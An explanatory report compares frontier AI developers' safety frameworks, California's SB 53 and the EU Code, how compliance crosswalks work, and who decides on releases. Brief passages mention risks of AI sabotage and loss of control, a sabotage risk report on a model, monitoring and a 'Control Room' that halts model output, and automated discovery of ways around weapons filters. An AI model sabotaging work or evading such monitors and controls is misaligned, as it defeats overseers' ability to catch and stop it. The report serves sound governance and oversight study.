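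OpenAI copied most of the PF's biological and cyber thresholds into the FGF, its legal document. The two documents differ more in what happens after a model crosses a threshold. The PF lists safeguards for each level. Its strictest requirement applies at Critical, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In the FGF, OpenAI commits to measures that suit the model's capabilities and to withholding deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't list safeguards for each tier or promise to halt development at Tier 3.

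### How far Anthropic's documents correspond

Anthropic's announcement of the FCF names the risk areas the framework covers and mentions a tiered system, but doesn't describe the tiers. The announcement is therefore enough to compare the risks in the two documents, but not their levels.

The RSP has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. The FCF's corresponding area also includes radiological and nuclear threats. The RSP's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings corresponds to the FCF's area for AI sabotage and loss of control. Only the FCF covers cyberattacks. The RSP has a separate threshold for automating AI research, which the FCF lacks, although the FCF's tiers for loss of control might address some of the same dangers.

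Neither the RSP's thresholds nor the FCF's announced risk areas include harmful manipulation, so Anthropic needs a later version of the FCF or another document to meet its commitment under the EU Code.

The RSP also separates Anthropic's own plans for each threshold from its recommendations for the whole industry, listing them in two columns. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. The industry recommendation is more demanding and would probably require security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its work but does not commit to meeting them if its competitors do not. Someone who wants to know what Anthropic has promised must therefore separate the plans from the recommendations before comparing the RSP with the FCF.

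### The case for separation

The main argument for two documents is that legal penalties discourage ambitious promises. If the RSP had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company's three-day delay in testing in 2024 could have exposed it to a penalty, and its lawyers might have advised a vaguer promise. A voluntary policy lets a company set a demanding deadline, miss it slightly and admit the mistake without going to court.

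Some promises in the two voluntary policies support this argument. In the RSP, Anthropic commits to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. It also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious goals rather than hard commitments. If the roadmap were part of a legal framework, the company would have a reason to include only goals it was certain to reach. A cautious lawyer might also want to keep OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical out of a legal filing.

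A voluntary policy can also cover risks that are hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. After readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant capabilities. In July it revised the threshold again, so that a model would not cross it if AI tools only kept overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. It also acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to apply. A company would have good reason to keep such an unsettled definition out of a document that a court might have to interpret.

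The claim that voluntary policies can change faster has less support. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between December 2025 and July 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, reports that the FCF went through four versions in the same period. OpenAI published version 2 of the PF in April 2025 and was only rewriting it sixteen months later. The FCF, Anthropic's legal document, has therefore changed almost as often as its voluntary RSP and far more often than OpenAI's voluntary PF.

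SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without the state's permission, but after a material change the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legal exposure comes mainly from breaking the framework while it is in force, or from failing to publish and justify a change. Nolan's claim that a company cannot edit a legal framework without legal exposure is therefore too strong.

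Separation may also make it easier for a company to be honest when it can no longer keep a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. This argument supports honest revision under either design, since a company with a single document could admit its constraints too. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

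### The case against separation

The simplest objection to keeping two frameworks is that they can lead to different conclusions about the same model. For OpenAI, this risk is small for biological weapons, where their wording matches, and larger for self-improvement, where it doesn't. If staff conclude that a model is High under the PF but Tier 1 under the FGF, they have to explain why it needs stronger security under one and not the other. OpenAI can avoid this by always following the stricter result, but the FGF doesn't require it to.

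It may also be unclear which document binds the company. OpenAI says in the FGF that the PF and FGF "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the PF for more detail on how it decides whether to deploy a model. If OpenAI ignored that appendix, the Attorney General could argue that the reference made the appendix part of the legal framework. OpenAI could reply that it had only pointed readers to background information. Because the FGF refers to the PF for this detail, OpenAI could also change its decision-making process by editing only the PF.

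OpenAI has since described some of its practices outside both documents. In the FGF it said that it restricts models' outgoing network connections by default. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, OpenAI went further, saying that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. The post also described new safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator will find these practices harder to enforce if they appear only in a post rather than in OpenAI's SB 53 framework.

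The most serious objection to the two-document structure is that a company could put its ambitious promises in the document that nobody can enforce. Nolan warns that the structure could become "a place to hide". The absence of a promise to halt development from the FGF fits this warning. But OpenAI wrote that promise into version 2 of the PF five months before California enacted SB 53. The promise had never been in an enforceable document, and OpenAI chose not to add it to the new legal one. That is a weaker charge than moving the promise out of an enforceable document, but the omission still leaves California's Attorney General with less to enforce.

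Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in February 2026. If the RSP had been its legal framework at the time, Anthropic could still have removed the commitment by publishing the new text and a justification, and it published its reasons without being required to. A single document would have made a difference only if Anthropic had broken the commitment before changing it.

Voluntary commitments seem to weaken over time. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The figure is approximate because a language model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weakened. The study has no comparable figure for separate compliance documents, so it can't show that legal duties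 would have prevented the weakening.

Keeping two documents also makes changes harder to follow. If a promise disappears from one, a reader must search the other to learn whether the company dropped it or moved it. Zhu collected nine companion documents partly for this reason. At Anthropic, the legal document, the FCF, is harder to trace than the RSP. The company keeps old versions of the RSP online and has published marked-up copies showing most of the recent changes, but it has withdrawn the first three versions of the FCF from its portal. The FCF's changelog describes the differences, but readers cannot check the description against the earlier texts.

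### What would make either design work

Combining the documents would not by itself make a framework strong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve developers it assessed below 25% on how well they defined the level of risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The legal documents of 2026 only partly fix this. The FGF gives numbers for severe harm, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through "a holistic judgment" of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that the newer frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions.

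The texts support separate frameworks more for experimental goals and unsettled definitions than for thresholds that appear in both documents. Anthropic has good reason to keep its roadmap and its changing threshold for automated research in a voluntary policy. OpenAI has less reason to copy the Critical thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks into the FGF without the safeguards that accompany them in the PF. It could add those safeguards to the FGF and keep the PF for research and more ambitious goals. It could also state which document prevails when the two conflict, so that staff would not have to decide during a release.

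## How are overlapping requirements turned into one set of controls?

A developer may publish one or two safety frameworks, but its engineers usually run one set of tests and one security programme, so someone has to work out which test or approval meets which requirement. In *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law firm Steptoe advises companies to consider SB 53 and the EU AI Act together. One way to do this is with a crosswalk, which matches each requirement to the tests or approvals that meet it.

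Two papers explain the method and its limits in detail, although both concern AI governance in general rather than frontier developers. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) builds a crosswalk, or mapping between requirements, for AI in road traffic systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) examines the differences between rules that a crosswalk can hide.

No frontier developer appears to have published its internal crosswalk, the document that maps overlapping requirements to a single set of controls. The closest public documents, such as METR's marked-up template and Anthropic's Transparency Hub, cover only part of that mapping. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already committed to do. None of these links each legal duty to the team and the control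 that carry it out.

### Building the crosswalk

Butt and colleagues used a five-phase procedure to merge three texts: ISO 42001, the management standard for AI; the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the part of the EU AI Act on high-risk systems, such as AI that manages road traffic. The Act places different duties on general-purpose models.

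1. **Extraction.** The researchers split each text into single obligations that someone could assess separately. A sentence telling a company to test a model and publish the results, for example, contains two obligations. They gave each one an identifier, a one-sentence statement and a note of the least evidence that would prove it. This produced 154 obligations: 55 from ISO, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from NIST.
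2. **Coding.** They labelled each obligation with its subject area, the type of duty, the evidence it needs, who is responsible and the stage of the system's life at which it applies.
3. **Overlap analysis.** They compared obligations in pairs. Two obligations belong together only if they require the same action on the same object, such as a dataset, a supplier or an incident. The researchers also asked whether one document would satisfy an assessor checking either obligation, and whether one obligation was stricter.
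4. **Synthesis.** They wrote one control objective for each group and kept a link to every source. Where one source took precedence, they recorded why.
5. **Evidence mapping.** They matched each control to a document that would prove it and to the part of the traffic system that could produce that document.

The result was 12 controls and 20 supporting documents. The links to the sources let an ISO auditor start from a clause and find the control that meets it. When a law changes, staff can also use the links to find every control that depends on the amended article.

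The rule about objects and actions keeps some obligations separate even when they seem natural to merge. Twelve of the 154 obligations concerned the data used to train and test a system. Some required the data to be relevant, representative and complete, while others required a check for unfair bias. These obligations shared an object but required different actions, so the researchers wrote separate controls for data quality and bias. A single report could still serve as evidence for both.

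A frontier developer could treat the yearly review of its safety framework in the same way. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year, and the Code requires an assessment at least every 12 months, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Both require a review of the framework, so one review can meet both duties. However, OpenAI also commits in the FGF to write a plan to fix the problem if the review finds that it has not followed the Code. That step applies only to the Code, so a crosswalk would keep it as a separate European addition linked to the shared review.

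### Deciding which requirement is stricter

Merging obligations safely requires an exact definition of "stricter". Requirement A is stricter than requirement B if everything that satisfies A also satisfies B, but not the reverse. For example, a rule to test a model before release and every six months afterwards is stricter than a rule to test it before release.

A company can sort most pairs of overlapping requirements, A and B, by asking whether everything that satisfies A also satisfies B, and whether everything that satisfies B also satisfies A. If both answers are no, the company must also ask whether anything satisfies both.

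| A's solutions all satisfy B? | B's solutions all satisfy A? | Relation | What the control should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equivalent | Either one |
| Yes | No | A is stricter | A |
| No | Yes | B is stricter | B |
| No | No, but some solutions satisfy both | Partly overlapping | Both A and B |
| No | No, and nothing satisfies both | Incompatible | Neither, until someone chooses |

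Suppose one rule requires tests every three months and another requires a test by an outside laboratory once a year. The first rule requires more frequent tests, but meeting it doesn't guarantee meeting the second, because a company could run all its tests in-house. A company could satisfy both by testing quarterly and having an outside laboratory carry out one of the tests each year.

Some requirements are incompatible. For example, a law might require a developer to publish its test transcripts in full while a security rule forbids it to reveal what the model said about making a toxin. The developer might ask for an exemption, stay out of one market or withhold the model, but no mapping technique can determine which it should do. Butt and colleagues have no separate category for this case. When neither requirement is stricter, their procedure combines them, which works only if both can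 be met at once. A developer that adopts the procedure should therefore add a check for this, or it could write a control that nobody can carry out.

Strictness also differs from legal force. Butt and colleagues cite both in their risk assessment control, which gives precedence to the AI Act as mandatory and strictest. But a voluntary promise can demand more than a statute, as OpenAI's promise to halt development at the PF's Critical level does. A team that always gives precedence to the binding text may drop the more demanding promise without noticing.

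### How well the method has been tested

Butt and colleagues wrote a program that follows every link from obligation to control to document and back, and it found no broken links. They then ran the program on four invented traffic systems, from a city junction with twelve AI components and three owners to a rural one with two components and one owner. In the systems that spanned vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, the active controls covered about 92% of the obligations. Most of the uncovered obligations concerned internal audits, dealings with regulators and similar organizational work.

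The crosswalk also reduced the number of documents from 37 to 20, a 46% reduction. The 37 comes from the researchers' own list of what a company would produce if it handled each text separately. With a list of 33 documents, the reduction would be 39%, and with 41 it would be 51%. No company has confirmed any of these lists.

These results show that the catalogue is orderly, but not that its mappings are correct. No independent expert checked the mappings, and no traffic operator supplied data or reviewed the invented systems. Butt and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They plan to have two outside practitioners code a sample of 30 obligations and to measure how often the two agree. They say the crosswalk will need revision if agreement is poor, however well the program runs.

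Two inconsistencies in the paper suggest that it needs outside checking. It states that ISO 42001's annex has nine control areas, but its catalogue cites twelve. It also attributes 18 obligations to the documentation control in one place and 16 in another. A program that only checks that every link has a target can't detect a link to the wrong clause.

The number of controls also depends partly on judgment. When the researchers merged the obligations more loosely, they got eight controls, which did as well as the original twelve on every structural measure except the number of controls. They kept twelve because the looser version combined work that different people do at different times, such as designing human oversight and stepping in to stop a system. Very narrow grouping produced 36 controls, each drawn from a single text, so it didn't combine requirements from different texts.

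### An example: three reports for one model

Suppose a large developer is about to release a frontier model in California and the EU. SB 53 requires a transparency report, the Code requires a Model Report, and the company's own policy requires a system card.

The developer first separates the duties. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 on frameworks and reports, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it must document its assessment of systemic risks and give the AI Office its Model Report. The developer's own policy requires it to publish its main safety tests.

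Publishing a summary and sending a report to a regulator involve similar objects but different actions, so the object-and-action rule would keep the duties separate as written. The developer can solve this by splitting each duty further, into making a record of the tests and delivering it. Every duty requires the record, so the developer can merge the record-making parts and keep the deliveries separate.

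The shared control might read: "Before release, the evaluation team approves one dated record of every risk test, its result and its known limits. Every release report takes its figures from that record." The crosswalk would link this control to the Californian section, to the Code's commitment on Model Reports and to the company's policy. Three other controls would cover publishing the transparency report, sending the Model Report and publishing the system card.

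The developer can then go through the contents field by field.

| Information | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Report | System card | What can be shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses of the model** | Intended uses and general restrictions | Past and expected uses | Usually included | One description |
| **Public contact** | Required | Not required | Optional | The published documents only |
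| **Design and training** | Not required | Required | Company decides | Only what the company is willing to publish |
| **Intended behaviour** | Not required in detail | Required | Company decides | One text, if it is already public |
| **Test results** | Summary | Detailed results with sample inputs and outputs | Company decides how much | The figures, but not dangerous samples |
| **Conclusion on risk** | Catastrophic risk as California defines it | Systemic risk as the EU defines it | Company's own thresholds | Nothing without a separate check |
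| **Outside evaluators** | How far they were involved | Their reports, where available | Company decides | A description of their role |
| **Reasons for release** | Steps taken under the published framework | Detailed case that the risk is acceptable, and what would undermine it | Company decides | A summary |

California's SB 53 lets a developer include the required transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card. The developer can therefore publish one document that satisfies both the law and its own policy, as long as it adds any required information the card might lack, such as a way for the public to contact the company.

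A company that publishes its rules for the model can also easily share its description of intended behaviour across requirements. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a GovAI technical report, a Model Report must describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. Much of that could come from a public document such as Anthropic's constitution.

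Other fields have to contain different information for different readers. A regulator may need to see what a model wrote when testers asked how to grow a dangerous pathogen, but publishing those answers could help someone do it. The system card can give the score and describe the test, while the Model Report contains the samples. Trade secrets about training can also go to the AI Office without appearing on the company's website. The Model Documentation Form for the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already marks which reader each item is for. A developer could add the same marks to its crosswalk.

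The two reports can also be due at different times, so the shared record has to be ready by the earlier deadline. California's report is due before or when the developer deploys the model, which Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* explains as making it available to third parties. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the European market, but if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The order of the deadlines depends on where the model launches first. For example, if it launches in California in March and in Europe in May, the Californian report is due first.

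The documents can also start to differ after release. OpenAI says it will update a Model Report if new uses or connections to its other systems materially increase a model's risk, and will consider an update for its most capable models every six months. California requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. An old model connected to a powerful new tool might therefore need an updated European report while the Californian one stays the same. The developer should check the public system card whenever it updates the European report, because the card may now mislead readers about the risk.

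OpenAI treats the Californian and European reports as one document, but that document probably needs at least two versions because the Model Report contains material that may be unsafe to publish. The summary of risks from internal use needs its own row in the crosswalk because it goes to California's Office of Emergency Services on a separate schedule.

### Where a mapping fails unnoticed

A crosswalk can list a control in every row and still be wrong. Dhiman argues that tables matching clauses to clauses tend to obscure differences in the rules' legal status, in who or what they govern, and in how they define risk.

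Legal status is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a developer's row on protecting model weights lists SB 53, the EU Code and ISO 27001, with a current ISO certificate as evidence. The certificate shows that the company runs a management system that meets the standard, but the Attorney General could still find that the company broke a specific promise in its published framework. Dhiman makes the same point about ISO 42001 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Certification will help prove compliance with those rules only once the EU has adopted official standards for that purpose.

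A standard can also lose its legal effect while its text stays the same. Colorado's original AI law let companies use ISO 42001 or the NIST framework as the basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A crosswalk that recorded only the standards' clauses would not have shown the change.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to particular systems and to companies in particular roles, such as the provider that sells a system or the deployer that uses it. ISO 42001 applies to an organization's management, and the NIST framework describes activities over a system's life. A company may therefore use one control to meet several obligations, or need several controls to meet a single obligation.

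This difference casts doubt on one of Butt and colleagues' mappings. They say the AI Act's data rules are stricter than ISO's data-management controls, so any company that meets the AI Act's rules also meets ISO's controls. But a company could document the data for one high-risk traffic system thoroughly and have no data rules elsewhere in the organization. It might then satisfy the AI Act but fail the ISO audit. If so, the two requirements only partly overlap, and the control should cover both.

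A company's role can change too. Butt and colleagues describe a transport authority that retrains a supplied model on local traffic. The authority may legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties, even though the equipment and its location stay the same. A frontier developer similarly needs to record the responsible company in each row, because different companies in the same group can have different duties. OpenAI's American and Irish companies, for example, are responsible for complying with different laws.

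A subtler error is to combine different assessments of risk into one. Dhiman describes a medical system that decides which scans a radiologist should see first. The AI Act classes it as high-risk because of its purpose, even if careful measurement suggests that little risk remains once the radiologist checks its work. A table with a single column for risk would force the company to pick one answer or average them. Dhiman recommends recording every assessment, so that a low measured risk never overrides a legal classification.

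The definitions of catastrophic risk and systemic risk overlap, but some cyberattacks count only as systemic risks, the term used in European rules. If a frontier developer's crosswalk, the table that matches overlapping requirements, records only that an attack is not a catastrophic risk, the European team could wrongly skip its assessment. The crosswalk therefore needs a column for each definition and another for the company's own thresholds.

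Dhiman's conceptual argument rests on the texts and two hypothetical examples, and nobody has tested the proposed taxonomy in the field. The argument gives good reason to expect these errors, but it can't show how often companies make them or how serious the consequences are.

Dates need their own column as well. Butt and colleagues planned their adoption timetable around the AI Act's August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems, but noted that it might move. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline to December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others. The duties stayed largely the same, so a crosswalk with a separate date column would have needed few changes beyond the new dates.

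## Who owns each duty, and who decides when duties collide?

A crosswalk can list a team for every control, but it doesn't establish who decides when those teams disagree. A developer also needs rules for who owns a risk, who challenges the owner and who can stop a release.

### Three lines and four responsibilities

Many banks and insurers divide this work using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promotes. At an AI developer, the first line is the teams that build and run the models, who own the risks because their daily choices create them. Specialists in risk, safety and compliance form the second line. They help the builders with tests and rules, and object when an assessment looks too generous. Internal auditors are the third line. They check the work of both groups and report to the board, so that the managers they examine can't suppress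 the results.

Suppose a research team is training a model that may be good at cyberattacks. The head of research is the risk owner. A risk specialist helps design the tests and questions the results. Months later, an auditor picks five releases and checks that the tests took place before each launch. The auditor takes no part in designing the tests, because otherwise she would be checking her own work.

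The model is harder to apply to a safety team that also builds things. Engineers who train a filter to block questions about weapons have made part of the product, so someone else should judge whether the filter works. You therefore can't tell which line a team belongs to just because its name includes the word "safety".

The EU Code's Commitment 8 covers similar ground but separates four responsibilities.

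| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| **Ownership** | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| **Support and monitoring** | Helping with risk assessments and checking how the process works | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
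| **Assurance** | Giving the board evidence that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The strictest part of this list bars one executive from both monitoring the risks and running the business that creates them. A signatory can still choose another structure if it suits the company and its risks, and smaller companies can use simpler ones. SB 53 is looser still, because it requires a large developer to describe its internal governance in its framework but doesn't require different people to hold different roles.

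Commitment 8 also requires signatories to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A manager responsible for monitoring has little control over the risk if they depend on the research team for that computing power.

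Outside evaluators can also fill different roles. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to support than to assurance. METR's role is closer to assurance because it will assess the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

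### OpenAI: a group advises and the chief executive decides

A release decision under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions for the release.

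The recommendation goes to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and can act without the SAG's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse a decision where necessary.

In 2026 OpenAI used the PF's highest level, Critical, for the first time. On 7 August it determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September, after further tests, so the company had tightened its controls before it was certain. Its August post describes those controls but doesn't mention the SAG, so outsiders can't tell who argued for them.

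OpenAI added more decision points that autumn, so a model now needs one safety review to move from research to employee use and another to move from there to the public. OpenAI wrote in November that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so it is unclear which decisions the group sees.

Splitting OpenAI's duties between two companies complicates the last step. The American company is responsible for SB 53, and the Irish company, whose directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, is responsible for the EU Code. The FGF leaves the details of deployment decisions to the PF, which gives the final decision to the chief executive and doesn't mention the Irish company. Neither document establishes whose decision would stand if the chief executive approved a release and the Irish directors objected. The directors could presumably refuse to put the model on the European market,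 but OpenAI hasn't published a rule saying they can.

Different people also control changes to the two documents. The SAG reviews changes to the PF, and the chief executive or a designee decides on them. OpenAI's lawyers are in charge of updating the FGF, and several officers can propose changes, including the chief compliance officer, the head of security and the head of preparedness. Material changes to the FGF go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight. OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

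### Anthropic: two officers, a board and a trust

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The May 2025 version had already committed the company to keeping this post. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient and whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This gave the board and the trustees time to object, but the release didn't need their approval.

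In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which assess the risks of all its deployed models. The officer still carries out the policy, so the same two people probably still make the release decisions. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer, and promised the trustees regular briefings. The trustees can use these powers to test management's evidence, but not to veto a release.

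The Trust's strongest power is indirect. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board. That majority could replace a chief executive who ignored safety advice, but this would be a slow way to stop a launch planned for the following week. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. Their closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly account of the company's progress, gives them a public place to disagree.

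Security disputes at Anthropic may go to a separate body. In October 2024, the company planned an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by senior leadership, to oversee its security programmes. If the council works as planned, a disagreement about protecting model weights could go to it, while one about biological-weapons safeguards would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The choice of decision-maker matters more when the evidence is unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Rather than rely on those judgments alone, the company published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two careful people could have interpreted the same test results differently, so a different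 decision-maker might have reached a different conclusion.

### Google DeepMind: councils that approve

Google DeepMind gives committees a larger formal role. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may be close to a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches one, staff write a response plan, and a governance body reviews and approves it. The framework's examples of such bodies are the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company applies the framework.

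If a model reaches the dangerous level itself, the developers must write a safety case for releasing it. General release can go ahead only after the appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

On paper, this makes a council's approval a condition of release, whereas OpenAI's SAG only advises. But the framework doesn't assign each decision to a particular council or explain what happens if two of them disagree. Two of the councils belong to Google DeepMind, while the Trust and Compliance Council belongs to Google. Google signed the EU Code, so it needs to know what Google DeepMind's councils decide.

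### Where one person owns and approves a risk

OpenAI's rules concentrate the most power in one office. The chief executive is responsible for the company's growth, provides the resources for safeguards, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and accepts the remaining risk. SAG members serve one-year terms, so the chief executive could decline to reappoint a member who often recommended delay. The chief executive can also delegate the final decision, and the Preparedness Framework (PF) doesn't rule out delegating it to the head of product.

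At Anthropic, two people share the decision, but neither is necessarily independent of the business. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. When he approves a model's safeguards, he may be judging his own department's work. Anthropic could still satisfy Commitment 8 by assigning support and monitoring to an executive outside research. The board approves changes to the RSP, so the two officers can't relax the policy on their own to make a difficult release easier.

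Google DeepMind's councils have a similar overlap. In April 2025, the company said Shane Legg, its co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Senior people are useful on a council because they understand the models and can get their colleagues to act. But they also share responsibility for the company's success, so a council made up mainly of executives is a weaker check than its separate name suggests.

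### Setting objectives that teams share

Teams will conflict less often if they work towards the same objectives. The board or senior management can begin by agreeing on a risk tolerance, the amount of risk the company will accept. A usable statement of it might be "We will not release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless expert testers have spent 500 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and failed." A statement like "We take biological risk seriously" is too vague to settle an argument.

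Managers can then turn this tolerance into targets for each team. The research team might have to deliver the final model six weeks before launch, and the safety team might have to finish testing it within four weeks. The product team's launch would count as on time only if the model had passed those tests. Without that condition, the product team could meet its target by rushing the testers, who would miss their own target if they were thorough.

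Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public example of such goals. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date (1 January 2027), the company's "moderate confidence" of success and a test for completion. The method had to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The company compared its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

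The goal is easier to check than a promise to improve testing because it has a date and a standard for judging the result. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the published goal doesn't name the person responsible. Missing the date would not have stopped a release, since the company treats Roadmap goals as ambitions. The Roadmap can focus several teams on one piece of work, but the company still needs separate rules to decide whether a particular model is ready.

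It also changes as work progresses. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced a goal of launching ambitious research projects with more detailed goals for the projects it had launched. The company keeps completed and substantially changed goals in a public archive, so readers can check whether a new goal is easier than the one it replaced.

### Authority to stop

People close to the work should have the authority to stop it, because a committee may take days to meet. Under an arrangement OpenAI described in August 2026 for its most capable models, automated monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

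This rule matters most when people are unsure, because the safety team doesn't have to prove danger and the research team can't keep the work running by prolonging the argument. OpenAI's process leans toward release instead, since the chief executive can go ahead without waiting for the SAG.

Developers also need a technical way to carry out a stop order. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, describes a "Control Room" that can halt further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the shared system that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own off switch.

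Someone also needs to own the decision to restart work after a pause. After an earlier pause, OpenAI examined each workload separately before letting it resume. If the team delayed by a pause could restart the work without approval, it might do so as soon as the people who ordered the pause were no longer watching.

### One collision at three companies

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 15 June. Ten days before, testers find a way around its biological-weapons safeguards that works once in fifty attempts. The safety team wants three more weeks. The legal team reports that the required documents are ready and that no law sets a maximum failure rate. The product team has promised a large customer that date.

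The legal team may have answered too early. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and OpenAI's FGF rules out deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The lawyers can't confirm that the company has met the legal minimum until someone decides whether a failure rate of one in fifty is acceptable. The company should therefore settle that question before asking for final legal approval.

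The product team might also point out that a competitor already sells a similar model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in response, but only if it rigorously confirms that the competitor has released such a model without comparable safeguards and finds that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

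| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can intervene | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | SAG | Chief executive or designee | The board can reverse the decision, and its committee can review it; the Irish board oversees EU risk | Reports to the SAG, its decision and reasons, and a justification for accepting the risk |
| **Anthropic** | Safety staff and, on difficult questions, outside experts | Probably the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report | The company's assessment of the risk, including in its Risk Reports |
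| **Google DeepMind** | Staff who prepare the safety case | A governance body, such as one of the councils | No published rule | The response plan and the safety case |

At OpenAI, the SAG could recommend a compromise, such as launching on 15 June for the one customer, with biology questions blocked, and releasing the model to everyone else in July. If the chief executive preferred a full launch, the SAG's reasoning would stay on file, and employees could ask for a summary of its recommendation. OpenAI would also have to document why the risk was acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. For example, the conclusion might no longer hold if the bypass began to work once in ten attempts.

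In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the RSP doesn't require it. Its safety team could therefore argue against a launch without showing that the launch would break the policy. But management isn't obliged to pause, so the team would still have to persuade the two officers.

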